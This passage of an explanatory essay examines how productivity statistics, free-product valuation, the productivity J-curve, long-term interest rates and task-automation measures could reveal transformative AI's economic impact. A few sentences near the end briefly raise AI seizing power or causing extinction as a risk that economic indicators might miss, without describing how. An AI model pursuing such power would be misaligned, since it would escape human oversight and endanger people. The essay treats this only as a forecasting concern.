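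Economic statistics may lag behind a transformation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues find that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate into the economy. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that adoption was already widespread but shallow. The executives reported larger productivity gains than those measured. In a model from the volume edited by Agrawal and colleagues, a sudden supply of machine "geniuses" might do little at first, because their main advantage is in solving unusual problems and managers have designed most work so that it doesn't require solving them.

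The other explanation is that these abilities matter less economically than they seem to. Suppose a programmer spends a third of the week writing code, and AI makes coding ten times faster. This saves 30 per cent of the week, so the programmer can do 43 per cent more work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only 50 per cent, because meetings, testing and deciding what to build would take as long as before. If programmers earn 2 per cent of national income, a 30 per cent saving on their work is worth 0.6 per cent of national income. A proof about fluid flow adds even less to measured output, at least until someone finds a use for it.

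Ben Jones reaches a similar conclusion about research. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he finds that AI's coverage of many tasks matters more than extreme ability at a few. Mathematics and software suit AI unusually well because a computer can often check the answer, so progress there may exaggerate what AI can do elsewhere.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but the lag seems to account for more of the gap so far. If METR's recent pace held throughout the year, public models first managed eight-hour tasks in about May 2026, so the latest productivity figures cover only a few months of their use. Firms that adopted AI early and heavily will provide a better test. If their productivity keeps rising for years as they reorganise, the small effects of 2026 were mostly a delay, but bottlenecks are the better explanation if it levels off after a modest gain. Soto and colleagues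 would treat a widening productivity gap between exposed and unexposed industries as early evidence of AI's effect, though the gap may widen for other reasons.

### Free and improved products

Official statistics could also fail to record benefits that have already arrived. GDP mostly counts products at the price buyers pay, so it leaves out much of the value of free ones. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had about 15.5 million standard subscribers in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 96 per cent of users were not paying. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that companies also add AI features to existing products without raising prices.

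Free chatbots alone are unlikely to hide a transformation. One method Coyle and Poquiz discuss values a free service at the price of its paid version. At $20 a month, a billion free users would receive $240 billion of benefits a year, or about 0.2 per cent of world output. Unmeasured benefits in the United States would have to increase by more than $700 billion every year to hide a tripling of US TFP growth. The subscription price is only a rough guide, since most free users have decided the paid version isn't worth it to them, while some subscribers would pay far more.

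Official statistics could miss much larger gains from improvements in quality. Statisticians often measure hospitals' output by their costs or revenue, so more accurate diagnoses may not count as extra output. Health care makes up roughly 18 per cent of US GDP. If AI made it 5 per cent more effective each year at the same cost, and statisticians recorded none of the improvement, official figures would understate GDP growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year.

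AI could even lower measured output while making people better off. If a chatbot correctly tells a patient that a rash is harmless, the patient avoids a doctor's appointment and GDP no longer includes the fee. Coyle and Poquiz call this "output-saving technical change." If the doctor sees someone else instead, total output may not fall, but the statistics would still leave out the time and money the first patient saved.

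The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* reports that the US national accounts have no line item for AI. Better data on AI purchases would help, but even perfect data could miss changes in how people work. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of steam power, where tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more engines and more cotton but not the rise of the factory. An economist would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that change. Measures of industries and occupations are therefore worth keeping even if growth is the main test.

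### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business causes a different measurement error, because much of the cost comes before the benefit. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For one year, 20 of them stop their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Output falls from $10 million to $8 million with the same number of workers, so measured productivity falls by 20 per cent.

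But the firm has also put $2 million worth of work into better methods, which its accounts don't list as an asset. The following year all 100 workers return to production, and the new methods add $0.5 million to output. Measured output rises 31 per cent, from $8 million to $10.5 million. If the accounts had counted the redesign as an investment, they would have shown output of $10 million in the first year and, in the second, a return on that investment.

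Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that the same thing happens across an economy when a general-purpose technology arrives. Measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, in the shape of a J. Their formula for the error in the growth rate is, in simplified notation:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = m × s × (growth of I − growth of K)

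Here I is measured investment in the technology, K is the stock of capital it has built up, s is that investment as a share of output, and m is the value of unmeasured investment that accompanies each measured dollar. In the example below, m is 3 and true TFP growth is always 2.1 per cent, about one point above the CBO's projection for the United States:

| Stage | Growth of I | Growth of K | s | Error | Measured TFP growth |
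|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment boom | 40% | 20% | 2% | 3 × 0.02 × 20 = 1.2 points | 0.9% |
| Investment levels off | 0% | 10% | 4% | 3 × 0.04 × (−10) = −1.2 points | 3.3% |
| Steady growth | 3% | 3% | 4% | 0 | 2.1% |

During the boom, AI would seem to be holding productivity back. Once investment levelled off, measured growth would reach the threefold threshold of 3.3 per cent, even though true growth had not changed. It couldn't stay there for a decade, because K can't keep growing by 10 per cent a year when investment is flat. But a test covering only a year or two could miss AI's effect during the boom and exaggerate it afterwards.

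Official statistics missed productivity gains from earlier computing that were large in total but modest in any one year. A revised version of *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that, after adjusting for unmeasured investment related to software and hardware, US TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. By this estimate, the official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. The paper found a small but growing effect for AI.

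This gives little reason to think a transformation is already hidden in the 2026 figures. If most firms use AI only lightly, they probably haven't spent enough on reorganisation to lower measured productivity by much. Data-centre construction is enormous, but statisticians count most of it.

The method is also less reliable during a boom, because it infers the value of unmeasured assets from companies' market values and so assumes that investors price companies correctly. If AI shares are overpriced, the calculation would count speculation as useful investment. Productivity would also be low during an investment boom if the technology were disappointing, so only a later rise in productivity can show that the investment paid off.

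### Interest rates as an early signal

Financial markets could react long before output does, because investors care about the future. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates, which exclude inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. Lenders would therefore demand a higher return in both cases. A common textbook approximation is:

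real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + c × expected growth in consumption per person

The number c measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. If impatience adds 1 per cent, c is 1, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 per cent. Suppose investors become certain that growth will jump to 10 per cent in ten years. The short-term rate would then be 3 per cent for ten years and 11 per cent for the next twenty, so a thirty-year bond should pay about 8.3 per cent today. If they expected growth to stay at 2 per cent but a 5 per cent yearly risk of extinction after ten years, the bond should pay about 6.3 per cent.

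An interest-rate test could therefore give years of warning, including of disasters that would never appear as GDP growth. Chow and colleagues found that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* still discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

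The link between AI and interest rates is less certain than the formula suggests. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which people differ and growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent, but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6 to over 20 per cent. A plausible reason for the fall in the safe rate is that workers who expect to lose their wages would want safe savings, even if the average person were becoming much richer.

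The evidence from AI model releases is also hard to interpret. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reports research on US bond yields around major releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple economic model, this means investors came to expect less growth or worry less about extinction. In the model with unequal effects, it could mean they had started to take AI more seriously.

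Interest rates also respond to many things besides AI. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated the effects of both AI and tariffs on the long-run real rate. Government borrowing and an ageing population also affect rates, as does the demand for money to build data centres, which would push rates up even if AI later proved disappointing. An interest-rate test gives an earlier signal, but it can't reliably identify the cause of a change or distinguish prosperity from catastrophe.

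Kokotajlo thinks the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better guide than world output. AI companies' share prices also reflect AI more directly than interest rates do. But a company's value depends on the profits it can keep, so strong competition could keep AI companies' valuations low even as their products transformed other businesses, and a secret government project would have no share price.

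### Measuring tasks directly

Task-level automation is a more direct early indicator. Davidson's later report, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that going from 20 to 100 per cent requires about 10,000 times more effective computing power in training, a measure that counts both more computing and more efficient methods.

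Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods make models three times more efficient each year. If efficiency improved at that rate and nothing else changed, a 10,000-fold increase would take a little over eight years. If developers also quadrupled the computing power they used for training each year, it would take less than four. Much of that period could pass before an economy's ten-year productivity average moved very far.

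A task measure could also detect abilities that governments or companies weren't using commercially, if outsiders could test the systems. That makes it more useful than GDP for Kokotajlo's purposes, though an average across tasks could miss the particular abilities needed to seize power.

A task threshold doesn't provide evidence about economic effects. A model may complete a task in a test but cost too much to use, or fail at work that requires a company's private records and cooperation between departments. METR's tests also concentrate on software and machine learning, so their results may not apply to nursing or sales. Economists who expect only moderate growth even after rapid AI progress could accept that AI had met almost any task threshold without changing their forecasts.

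Adoption surveys are somewhat closer to the economy. The US Census Bureau asks firms about AI use every two weeks, much more often than productivity figures appear. But its headline figure would count a firm that used AI to write one advertisement the same as a firm that rebuilt its whole business around AI.
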